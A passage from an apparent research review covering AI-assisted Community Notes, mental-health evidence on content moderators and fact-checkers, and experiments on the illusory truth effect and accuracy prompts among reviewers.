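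The R Street Institute estimated that about 6,200 of 7,040 stalled AI notes would be published if enough people rated them. That is probably too high, because it assumes that stalled notes are as good as those that received a verdict. Volunteers choose what to rate and may skip a note because it is weak or unnecessary.

Volunteers can also improve AI notes as they rate them. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft when a top writer asks for one, then revises it using raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim improved the note's score most, so raters sometimes supply knowledge the model lacks.

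But Collaborative Notes were published less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, mainly because too few people rated them. Each revision counts as a new note, which may spread the ratings across several versions. Most Collaborative Notes were on posts with no other notes, so they could still extend coverage if more people took part.

The number of human writers began falling before AI notes became common, so AI notes can't be the main cause. Indicator reported that 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote at least one note each month in 2024, but that the number mostly declined in 2025. Japanese was an exception, with Indicator finding that 8% more people wrote notes in the language. R Street Institute found that the number of notes written by humans stayed fairly stable through March 2026.

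Among posts with published notes in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that AI adds to human work. It could also mean that some people would have written a note if an AI program hadn't already done so. If AI programs write notes on most of the easy posts, new volunteers will have to start with harder ones, where their notes are less likely to be published. Laprevotte points out that people whose first note is published are much more likely to write again.

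## Psychological distress among people who review harmful content

Paid moderators have to review whatever reaches their queue, which may include torture, child abuse and hate speech as well as false claims, while volunteers who rate Community Notes can close a post that upsets them. Researchers have found high rates of distress among moderators but have hardly studied people who mainly review misinformation.

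### Trauma, burnout and general distress

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can develop after someone experiences or witnesses actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Its symptoms fall into four groups: unwanted memories or images, avoidance of reminders, negative changes in mood and beliefs, and hyperarousal, such as sleeplessness or being constantly on guard.

Secondary trauma means similar symptoms that come from seeing or hearing about other people's suffering. Some researchers call it vicarious trauma, especially when the exposure changes how people see themselves and the world. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, allows a PTSD diagnosis after repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's trauma. Exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of someone's work, as McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues note in *No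 Evidence of Protection* (2026). A moderator who watches killings all week could therefore qualify, but a user who saw the same videos outside work could not. The Lowfield post would not qualify in either case, because a photograph of brown water shows no death, serious injury or sexual violence.

*The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) describes burnout as emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Burnout doesn't require traumatic material, so people who review only dull falsehoods can experience it too.

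### What a screening questionnaire can show

Most studies of moderators rely on short questionnaires. One such questionnaire, the CORE-10, has ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 40. Researchers associate a score of 13 or more with clinical depression, and 25 or more indicates severe distress.

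Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, explain that screening helps to decide who needs a professional assessment, and that someone with a low score may still need help. A high score is not a diagnosis, and the share of people above a cut-off can be much larger than the share who have the disorder, for the same reason that classifiers produce many false alarms when misinformation is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 moderators have depression, and a questionnaire flags 8 of them and 18 of the other 90. Then 26% score above the cut-off, although only 10% have depression.

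Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave 19 American moderators questionnaires and clinical interviews. Five scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Eight scored above the cut-off for depression, and the interviewers found a current mood disorder in three. The group is too small to give a reliable error rate for the questionnaires, but the gap is a reason for caution about the same team's larger survey, which used questionnaires alone. In that survey, 43 of 166 moderators recruited through international contractors (25.9%) scored above the PTSD cut-off. The paper also gives a rate of 47.8% for only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

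Questionnaires are more useful for comparing groups, if the questions suit everyone who answers them. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested such questionnaires in related occupations. One that is widely used, the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, was written for clinicians with traumatised clients, on the assumption that workers can choose their cases, which many moderators can't. The studies they reviewed had tested it in only three languages.

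### Distress at one moderation company

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry, and 160 responded. Most respondents were men, most worked in Asia, and their average age was 30.

On the CORE-10, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, although the figure in the paper's abstract is "over a quarter". About a third (33.75%) scored 13 or more, the level researchers associate with depression. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier study of 535 adults from the general population. On a separate questionnaire, 28.8% had low wellbeing.

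The high response rate limits how far the missing answers could change the result. The rate of moderate to severe distress across the whole workforce would be about 20% if none of the 40 or so people who didn't respond had it, and about 40% if all of them did. These figures apply only to this company, since moderators elsewhere may see worse material or have less support.

The 46 moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher for distress on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. These differences are adjusted for sex, age, location and time in the job. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more distress. But the two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the difference was between daily exposure and anything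 less.

Of the 46 moderators exposed to harmful content daily, 16 scored 10 or below, which is outside the clinical range, compared with 75 of the other 114 moderators.

Secondary trauma followed the same pattern. Moderators with daily exposure scored nearly 9 points higher than either of the other groups on a 17-item scale scored from 17 to 85. The researchers designed this scale themselves, and it includes general statements such as "I often feel sad". Its scores correlated at 0.77 with the CORE-10, so the two results are not independent evidence of harm.

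### An earlier survey with higher rates

The same research group had previously run an open online survey, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. The group recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to share the link with colleagues.

| | Open survey | Company survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the CORE-10 | 188 | 160 |
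| Average age | 34 | 30 |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more | 47.6% | 33.75% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Self-selection may explain part of the gap in distress. Nobody knows how many moderators saw the open invitation and ignored it, and people whose work had hurt them had more reason to respond. With a true rate of 24.4% in both populations, the open survey would still have produced a rate of 34.6% if distressed moderators had been about 1.6 times as likely as others to take part.

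However, the groups differed in other ways. The open survey had a larger share of women, who scored higher than men in that survey. It also had more Europeans, which would have narrowed the gap because they scored lower than Asian moderators. Low wellbeing was almost equally common in the two surveys, though it should have been more common in the open one if distressed people had been more likely to take it. Both rates were nearly twice the 15% usually found in community samples.

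In the open survey, 93.1% of participants scored outside the healthy range, including everyone with low or mild distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) misreports this figure as the share with moderate to severe distress.

### What the symptoms look like

Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators in eight countries, all of whom had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Images from work came back to them when they were with children or having sex with their partners. A couple avoided children. Others described nightmares, panic attacks and exhaustion, and one slept only two or three hours a night for a week.

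The interviewees also became more cynical about other people. A couple of the women grew suspicious of men in general, because any man might watch such material. Many moderators hid their work from friends and family to protect them, which left some feeling isolated.

Some interviewees said at first that the job had not affected them, then described past or present difficulties when interviewers asked more questions. People like them could score low on a questionnaire despite real symptoms. But repeated questions about harm may also encourage people to blame the job for ordinary bad days.

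A psychiatric clinic in Barcelona saw a more severe case in 2022. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who had worked as a moderator for five years, viewing sexual assault and child abuse. She had no psychiatric history. For a year she had suffered daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She feared intensely for her son's safety but avoided contact with him. Therapy and the antidepressant sertraline helped somewhat, but most of her symptoms persisted.

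One moderator's fears closely matched what she had seen at work, so the job is a plausible cause. But a single patient's case cannot show how often moderation leads to PTSD, since moderators who stay well don't seek treatment.

### Why these studies cannot settle the cause

Both surveys were cross-sectional, meaning each person answered only once, so they can show that daily exposure and distress are correlated but not which came first. Moderators also estimated for themselves how often they saw distressing content. Someone who is already anxious may find more posts upsetting and report more exposure, while someone who has become numb to violence may report little.

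In the open survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. They conclude that a good working environment protects moderators. They may be right, but distress could also make people withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about breaks. The loss of statistical significance also does not show that the link disappeared.

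Unlike Spence and DeMarco, Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and how many hours a day people spent on distressing content. Their participants typically spent four hours or less on it, perhaps because employers limited the time, so the study could easily have missed an effect of longer exposure.

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Their employer gave moderators a wellbeing service designed for their work, which may have helped.

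Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 American moderators with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. The two groups' questionnaire scores for PTSD and depression did not differ significantly. In the interviews, however, three moderators and none of the comparison workers had a current mood disorder. Eleven moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the comparison workers, but some of those episodes may have begun before the job.

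The interviewers also rated PTSD symptoms as more severe in moderators than in comparison workers, though usually well below the level of a disorder. This difference is partly due to the method, because the interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators met that condition because of their work, but only one comparison worker met it. When reassessed three months later, the groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders.

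Experiments can test causation more directly. McDonough and colleagues had 202 crowd workers act as moderators and judge 32 images, half of them clear violations such as a photograph of a dead body. They measured anxiety and mood before and after the task, then counted intrusive thoughts about the images. Because they were testing a protective technique, they showed everyone graphic images. A similar experiment could randomly assign people to graphic footage, hateful text or dull false claims, but it would measure reactions over minutes, not the effects of years in the job.

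### Who the studies miss

Surveys of current moderators leave out people who have quit, some of whom may have left because the work was harming them. One moderator interviewed by Spence and colleagues had noticed that staff left fastest from teams handling child exploitation and terrorism. If the most distressed people leave, a survey of those who remain will underestimate the harm and make long service look safer than it is.

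*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs from their first three months in the job. All of them were offered a resilience programme. Average secondary traumatic stress barely changed over the following year, and burnout rose slightly. But only 131 people had a third set of scores, taken after 11 to 16 months, and the missing scores may have affected the results.

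Judging from the published averages, the 180 people without a third reading were already doing slightly worse at the second survey. On scales from 10 to 50, they averaged 22.3 for secondary traumatic stress and 19.4 for burnout, compared with 20.4 and 17.7 for those who had a third reading. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, while others may have left or stopped answering, and the researchers don't know how many did each. The gaps are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if distressed people are more likely to drop out.

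TaskUs also screens job applicants for psychological traits that might put them at risk, so its moderators may be more resilient than most. The researchers work for the company, and the study had no comparison group. The study began after the moderators had started work, so it cannot show how they felt before they saw harmful content.

Confidentiality agreements keep other moderators out of research. Pendse and colleagues report that many moderators have to sign them, and Spence and colleagues suspect that fear of breaking them may have made some interviewees guarded. Language is another barrier, since Gauthier and colleagues recruited only English speakers and everyone in Spence and DeMarco's survey could read and speak English. Moderators who work only in other languages may have quite different conditions and less access to care.

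### How far the findings apply to misinformation

The surveyed moderators mostly reviewed harmful content other than misinformation. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 76.9% had seen hate speech, 35.6% humiliation and 34.4% child sexual abuse material, but the paper includes no figure for misinformation. In Gauthier and colleagues' survey of international moderators, 89.8% had reviewed pornographic or explicit content, 68.1% terrorism and 65.7% child abuse.

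TaskUs moderators saw misinformation, but Savio and colleagues couldn't separate its effects from those of other content because teams assigned to the worst material also received harmless posts, and teams with milder queues sometimes received very disturbing ones. Gonzalez and Matias include misinformation in their definition of content review and say researchers still need to find out whether harm varies by type of content. So none of these surveys gives a rate of distress for people who review misinformation.

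A false post can also be harmless to look at or extremely disturbing, so a single rate of distress among reviewers would be of limited use. The label "false" may cover a real video of a massacre with the wrong date, a conspiracy theory about a minority and a made-up statistic about water bills.

### Graphic footage with false captions

The findings on moderators apply most directly to people who verify graphic footage. Footage of a real killing is no less disturbing when its caption is false, and a fact-checker may have to replay it many times to work out where and when it was filmed.

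A 2019 article listed on Poynter's *Post-trauma disorders* page describes traumatic imagery as part of fact-checkers' daily work in India. For *The toll of fighting misinformation*, Roberts and Koliska (2025) interviewed 51 fact-checkers from 41 organisations around the world. Some said graphic images had affected their mental health. The interviews took place between June 2020 and March 2021, when the pandemic was adding to people's stress, and the study did not measure how common the problem was.

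Meedan's *Fact checkers and their mental health* (2022) describes interviews with 10 people who worked in fact-checking, verification and related fields. The researchers found volunteers unusually easily because the
volunteers' own experiences had drawn them to the study. Their accounts are therefore useful for understanding what distress is like, but a poor basis for estimating how many fact-checkers suffer from it.

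Open-source investigators, who use public videos and posts to document events such as war crimes, do similar work. *Safer Viewing*, a study of ways to protect them, notes that there is less research on secondary trauma in the human rights field than in professions such as policing and psychology.

Moderators and fact-checkers may differ greatly in how much harmful content they see. Spence and DeMarco describe moderators who decide on a post in 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift. A fact-checker usually sees far fewer videos but spends longer on each and learns more about the victims. It isn't clear which kind of exposure is worse, so moderators' rates of distress would be a poor estimate of fact-checkers' rates, even if both watched the same footage.

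### Hateful posts and conspiracy theories

People can also keep thinking about hateful text after reviewing it. Spence and colleagues quote a hate speech moderator from an earlier study by Jereza. Words and images from the job would flash through the moderator's mind without warning, and when the moderator saw a white man with a tattoo, they would start scanning him for hate symbols. Other moderators describe similar intrusive thoughts and constant alertness after viewing child abuse. A reviewer of conspiracy theories about a religious or ethnic group might react similarly, because much of that material is hateful as well as false.

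A few measurements come from people who label offensive text for AI research. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers asked annotators whether labelling toxic text affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without it. Of the annotators, 30.2% answered "much more" and 32.1% answered "a bit more". The researchers asked most annotators several times and counted each person's most negative answer, so these figures describe people's worst moments during the work, not their usual state.

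*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported a much milder result. In that project, 120 people answered a similar question after trying to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules. Seven said the task had affected them about as much as similar tasks without harmful language, and seven said it had affected them less. The other 106 didn't think they had seen any harmful language, which probably explains much of the difference between the two projects. Later, two people skipped a conversation about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable.

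Neither project used a clinical questionnaire, so the answers cannot show how many annotators had symptoms of trauma or depression. The answers also concern offensive language in general, and the annotators did not judge whether anything was true.

*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) comes closest to covering hateful misinformation. Its annotators labelled messages that stirred up fear of Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups. The researchers met the annotators regularly to check on their mental health, but knew of no study on how such work affects people. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported the same lack of research on labelling hate speech. AlEmadi and Zaghouani's *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* (2024), cited in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), does study these effects, but for hate speech rather than false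 claims.

Annotators may find harmful content more distressing when it targets them. Dataset builders sometimes want people from the targeted group because they recognise insults and allusions that others miss. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), workshop participants worried that this work concentrates homophobic and transphobic abuse on queer annotators, who already face hostility elsewhere. They added that annotators in some countries could not safely explain why they were upset. These were the views of four people, not measurements. The same concern applies to a Muslim annotator who has to read many versions of a conspiracy theory about Muslims.

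### Dull false claims

Most of the claims that annotators label for datasets such as FEVER are neither violent nor hateful, so there is little reason to expect secondary trauma from checking a singer's nationality or the Lowfield test results. One moderator interviewed by Spence and colleagues had seen little turnover among people reviewing election misinformation, bullying or adult nudity, and said such content "doesn't really traumatise you as much". This is one person's impression, and people may stay in a job that makes them unhappy.

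People whose jobs don't involve graphic content can also have poor mental health. The comparison workers in Gauthier and colleagues' study did not expect to see distressing content, but 8 of the 26 scored above the cut-off for depression. Ten reported hazardous drinking, compared with two of the 19 moderators. The results don't show that labelling ordinary data causes distress, because some of the comparison workers were in customer support, which has its own strains, and the researchers collected part of the data during the pandemic.

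Futility may distress fact-checkers more than shock does. Many of those Roberts and Koliska interviewed felt frustration and despair because falsehoods they had already debunked kept coming back. Such despair is closer to burnout than to secondary trauma. Attacks from the public and politicians and worries about funding added to the strain, so the effect of the false claims themselves is hard to isolate.

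Some fact-checkers may also suffer moral injury, which The Self-Investigation's guide for fact-checkers, *Vicarious Trauma and Moral Injury*, distinguishes from vicarious trauma. Moral injury can follow when people commit, fail to prevent, witness or learn about acts that violate their deepest values. For example, a fact-checker might debunk a fake cancer cure, then learn that a reader has given up treatment to try it. This can be distressing even if the original post was not upsetting to look at. A questionnaire about trauma could miss this distress, and a count of hours spent on graphic content would certainly miss it.

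### Volunteers and users who flag

Volunteers may be affected differently from paid staff because they can usually choose what to review and when to stop. Spence and colleagues cite a study of volunteer moderators that found low levels of secondary traumatic stress, although other studies have found burnout. Those volunteers ran online communities, where they dealt directly with members and their disputes. Contributors to Community Notes have less contact with the people whose posts they judge, so the results may not apply to them.

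None of these studies measured distress in users who flag posts. The nearest evidence comes from a survey by Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, in which 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries said how upsetting they would find various imagined posts. This measures how people expect to react to harmful content, not how flagging affects them. Users have normally seen a post before they decide to flag it, so flagging adds little exposure. To find out whether flagging affects users, researchers would need to compare people who flagged a post with people who saw the same post and did nothing. Flagging might make people feel better because they have acted, or worse if the platform leaves the post up.

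## How reviewing false claims can change what reviewers believe

Reviewers may also come to believe some of the false claims they read, including dull ones that cause no distress. The main reason to expect this is the illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims seem more true. A moderator who saw the Lowfield caption on Monday may find it slightly more convincing on Thursday, without having learned anything new about the water.

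### Why familiar claims seem true

*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes the first demonstration of the truth effect, which Hasher and others published in 1977. People rated the truth of trivia statements in several sessions. They rated repeated statements as truer than those that appeared once, whether or not the statements were true.

The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easily people take in information. A claim is easier to read the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Trusting familiar claims is often reasonable, because much of what people hear from friends and reliable newspapers is true, but it misleads them when somebody keeps repeating a falsehood. According to a newer account, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a claim, such as "Lowfield", "tap water"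 and "contaminated", so the claim seems more coherent. Both explanations may be right, and both suggest that a reworded rumour can have the same effect as an exact copy.

Knowing the facts does not reliably protect people against repeated false claims. Repeating the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal makes it more believable even to people who know it is false, as Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh note in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (2020).

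### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, it estimated that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. For news headlines, the difference was only 0.17. Researchers usually choose trivia that people cannot easily judge either way, whereas many headlines are plainly plausible or implausible, which leaves less room for repetition to change their ratings.

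The effect depended heavily on what happened when people first met a statement.

| At first exposure | Average effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statement | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| Nothing indicated whether the statement was true | 0.43 |
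| Something indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 |

General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The effect was 0.34 when people received a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, but this gap was not significant once the researchers allowed for other differences between studies. Telling new moderators that their queue will contain falsehoods is therefore unlikely to protect them much.

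Marking a particular claim as false worked better. On average it reversed the effect of repetition, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The reversal was strongest when people received feedback after reading a statement. A plain "false" label gave an average effect of 0.04, which suggests that labels may cancel the effect of repetition without reversing it. But that average comes from only five results, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.38.

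The analysis excluded studies in which people saw a statement more than once before the final test, but a reviewer may see the same rumour dozens of times. Nearly all the research came from Europe and North America, while many moderators work in India and the Philippines.

### An experiment with working moderators

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company that also took part in the year-long study of distress. In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, did the following during a shift:

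1. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, eight true and eight false.
2. They filled in questionnaires about themselves, including their thinking style and how much COVID-19 worried them.
3. They rated the accuracy of 48 headlines from 1 (definitely inaccurate) to 6 (definitely accurate). These were the 16 they had already seen and 32 new ones, half of them false.

The researchers chose each moderator's first 16 headlines at random, so the repeated headlines were not simply more plausible than the others.

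Moderators rated repeated headlines 0.10 points higher on average than new ones. The researchers also counted ratings in the upper half of the scale as "true". By that measure, moderators judged 45.3% of new headlines and 48.5% of repeated ones true, a rise of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms. These percentages cover true and false headlines together, and repetition raised ratings by a similar amount for both, although the paper's abstract attributes the 7.1% rise to exposure to false claims.

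An increase of 3.2 percentage points over 16 repeated headlines amounts to about one extra "true" verdict for every two moderators. Whether a headline was true mattered far more, since moderators rated true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones. Moderators who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling the two apart, but the researchers found little evidence that it reliably protects people from the effect of repetition.

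### Rating accuracy first

An accuracy prompt is a request to judge whether a claim is accurate while reading it. Researchers first used these prompts mainly to discourage people from sharing false news. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand combined 20 experiments by their group and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10%. Both also worked on the TaskUs study, which tested whether a prompt could stop repetition from changing beliefs.

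The researchers first ran the test on members of the public, 997 in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. About half rated the first 16 headlines for interest, as the moderators had, and the rest rated them for accuracy. Everyone then rated the accuracy of all 48 headlines. The researchers repeated the test with 239 TaskUs moderators who had not taken part in the first experiment. The table gives results for false headlines, in points on the six-point scale.

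| Participants | Effect of repetition after rating interest | Change in that effect when people rated accuracy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Public, India | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| Public, Philippines | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Moderators | +0.09 | −0.15 |

When people rated the headlines' accuracy first, the effect disappeared in all three groups. In the Philippines, they even rated repeated false headlines slightly lower than new ones. The difference in India was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

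The result for moderators is less precise because far fewer of them took part. The data are compatible with a change as small as 0.02 points or as large as 0.28. Another 50 moderators started but did not finish, and the survey platform did not record which version they had. If the accuracy version led less careful people to quit, the prompt would look more effective than it was. However, the two groups were alike on nearly everything the researchers measured, and the result held when they adjusted for the remaining differences.

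The second moderator experiment also gave weaker support for the basic effect. Among moderators who first rated headlines for interest, repetition raised the combined ratings of true and false headlines by only 0.06 points, which could be due to chance.

Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google. TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators* presents the paper as the work of the company's wellness research division. A company that sells moderation services has little to gain from a finding that moderating can lead its staff to believe false claims, but it may welcome evidence for a cheap remedy. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data and published the data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

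### From a headline task to a moderation queue

The moderators took part at work, but they rated how interesting headlines were, which is not normally part of their job, and did not decide whether to remove anything. They rated accuracy only minutes after first seeing the headlines, all of which concerned one subject. They may also have already seen some of the "new" headlines in the news or in their own moderation queues, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

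The effect could be larger in a real review queue, where the same claims keep coming back. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effect grows with further exposures. But Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, 2025) cite research suggesting that heavy repetition of an advertising message can backfire once people recognise an attempt to persuade them.

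Moderators might also learn to distrust familiar claims if much of their queue is false. Bell and colleagues tested a similar idea with invented product claims, which they labelled as advertising or as the results of scientific studies. Advertising made up 20% of the claims for some participants and 60% for others. Repetition raised truth ratings equally in both groups, so seeing more advertising did not make people warier of familiar claims. But advertising can be true, and people might be more likely to learn this distrust from a queue full of obvious falsehoods.

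The protection from an accuracy prompt may not last. Ye and colleagues report that the benefit of judging truth first seems to fade after about two days, and Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week. Lin and colleagues tested the prompt only over minutes. A moderator who judged the Lowfield caption false on Monday could therefore find it more believable the following week. Judging it again each time it appeared might renew the protection, but none of these experiments tested that.

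### Moderators who came to believe conspiracy theories

Concern about moderators' beliefs began with press reports. For *The Trauma Floor*, an investigation for the technology site The Verge, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. Six moderators said that their colleagues were often receptive to conspiracy theories. A man who had audited other moderators' decisions said he had watched so many videos denying that 9/11 was a terrorist attack that he came to believe them. Another former employee had begun to question aspects of the Holocaust. Some moderators were horrified at first by the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, but then started to suspect that a survivor was too old to be a pupil.

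These accounts are good evidence that some moderators adopted beliefs they encountered at work, but they cannot show how many did, or whether the same people would have changed their minds in another job. Facebook told Newton that the accounts did not reflect most contractors' daily experience.

Repetition is also only one possible cause. The videos contained arguments and apparent evidence as well as claims. Colleagues spread the theories too, and one auditor tried to persuade others that the Earth is flat. Stress may also have contributed. In a follow-up newsletter, Newton quoted the psychologist Mike Wood, who said that conspiracy theories seem more plausible to people who are under stress or feel they have lost control of their lives. The man who changed his mind about 9/11 had been diagnosed with PTSD.

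Wood said in 2019 that existing research did not cover repeated exposure to conspiracy theories. Bowes and Fazio (2026) have since studied it in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* They asked 296 Americans to rate their interest in conspiracy theories and false trivia, then to judge the truth of those statements and some new ones. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average truth rating was 2.83 for new conspiracy theories and 2.91 for repeated ones, compared with 2.80 for new trivia and 2.95 for repeated trivia. The increase for trivia was not significantly larger than the increase for conspiracy theories in the main analysis.

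A shift of 0.08 points is far too small to explain why someone would stop believing that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. Months of repetition, persuasive videos, sympathetic colleagues and stress might together have a much larger effect, but neither the interviews nor the experiments can separate their contributions.

### Which question the reviewer answers

Moderators often do not need to decide whether a post is true. Those Newton interviewed had to decide whether a post broke Facebook's rules and, if so, which one. One spent less than 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day. Quartz's *Facebook content moderators end up believing conspiracy theories spread on the platform* points out that Facebook did not ban most conspiracy theories at the time. A moderator could therefore correctly leave up a video about 9/11 without considering whether its claims were true. The "accuracy" score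 managers gave moderators measured how often auditors agreed with their decisions.

Judging whether a headline is true on first reading may reduce the effect of repetition on how accurate it later seems. In two experiments reported in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020), Americans rated 16 headlines for either interest or truthfulness, then rated the accuracy of those and 16 new ones on a four-point scale. In the first experiment, with 172 people, repetition clearly raised accuracy ratings only in the interest group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 403 people and only political headlines, gave a clearer result. Among people who had rated interest, false headlines averaged 2.07 when new and 2.28 when repeated. Among those who had rated truthfulness, the averages were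 2.17 and 2.18.

Bell and colleagues found the same pattern with their product claims. In one experiment, 527 people only read the claims, and later rated them as truer than new ones. In the other, 519 people judged each claim's truth as they read it, and later rated old and new claims about equally. This may be because people who judge a claim store a mental "true" or "false" tag with it. When they see the claim again, they can sometimes recall the tag instead of relying on how familiar the claim feels.

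This explanation also fits the results for the advertising labels. The labels did not significantly change later ratings when people had only read the claims, but they slightly lowered ratings when people had judged whether the claims were true. A warning label may therefore affect reviewers more when they have to use it to make a judgement than when they only see it.

The evidence conflicts on whether prompting people to judge accuracy helps those who don't know the answer, such as a moderator who knows nothing about Lowfield's water supply. Calvillo and Smelter report that Brashier and colleagues found a benefit only when people knew enough to recognise a falsehood. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes the same limit, and reports that offering people a $1 bonus for accuracy did not remove the illusory truth effect. But in Bell and colleagues' experiments,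 judging accuracy removed the effect even though the brands were fictional and nobody could have known whether the claims were true.

A fact-checker who has phoned the water company has a much better reason to remember that the caption is false, so fact-checkers may be less susceptible than moderators. Lin and colleagues say researchers still need to test fact-checkers as a group. Annotators who label claims true or false also judge accuracy as part of their job. The students who labelled posts for EffiARA had a further advantage because they saw each post beside a claim they already knew was false.

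None of these experiments asked people whether a headline broke a rule. Asking whether a post breaks a rule against nudity or spam probably draws no more attention to its truth than asking whether it is interesting. But a moderator applying a rule against false health claims may have to consider accuracy anyway. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators whether a post is accurate, even when the decision does not depend on it.

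### From a changed belief to a wrong label

Lin and colleagues warn that moderators who start to believe repeated falsehoods may stop catching them, and that classifiers would then learn from worse labels. They did not test either effect, because they collected accuracy ratings rather than moderation decisions and did not train a classifier.

Suppose the whole shift from the first experiment carried over to reviewers' labels. If reviewers judged 1,000 posts that repeated familiar false rumours, they would wrongly label about 32 more of them true than if the rumours had been new. If only half of the posts were false, the shift would cause 16 extra mistakes on the false posts and prevent 16 on the true ones, so the total number of errors would not change. The damage therefore depends on how much of the material that reviewers see repeatedly is false. It would also be smaller if reviewers relied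 on written rules, evidence or a database of past verdicts instead of their own impressions.

Any such errors would be hard to detect, because reviewers who share a queue see the same popular rumours and their beliefs would tend to shift in the same direction. A majority vote would not remove these errors, and reviewers might even agree more often. Auditors who had seen the same rumours could also approve the wrong labels.

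Repetition may also make reviewers more confident in their wrong judgements. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, describe earlier evidence that people feel more confident about their judgements of repeated claims, whether or not those judgements are right. A project that turns annotators' confidence into soft labels would then treat some wrong answers as too certain.

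The nearest evidence on labels is a study in Soprano's thesis that followed annotators over time. The quality of judgements changed significantly among both new and experienced annotators. But practice, boredom and changes in the available evidence could all have caused this, so the result does not isolate the effect of repetition.

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign moderators to review some rumours many times over several weeks and others only once. They could then compare the moderators' labels for both sets with fact-checkers' verdicts, and train one classifier on each set of labels to see whether any difference in accuracy carries over to the classifiers.

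## What reduces harm to reviewers

Nearly all the protective measures researchers have studied aim to reduce distress, apart from accuracy prompts, which target the effect of repetition on beliefs. Most of the tests used graphic images or hateful text. Blurring might help a fact-checker who verifies war footage, but it doesn't help someone who spends the day reading false claims about water bills.

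### Blurring and greyscale

Blurring an image hides wounds and faces, and greyscale removes the red of blood. Either should make the image less upsetting while leaving enough detail to judge it. Facebook already lets its moderators use either.

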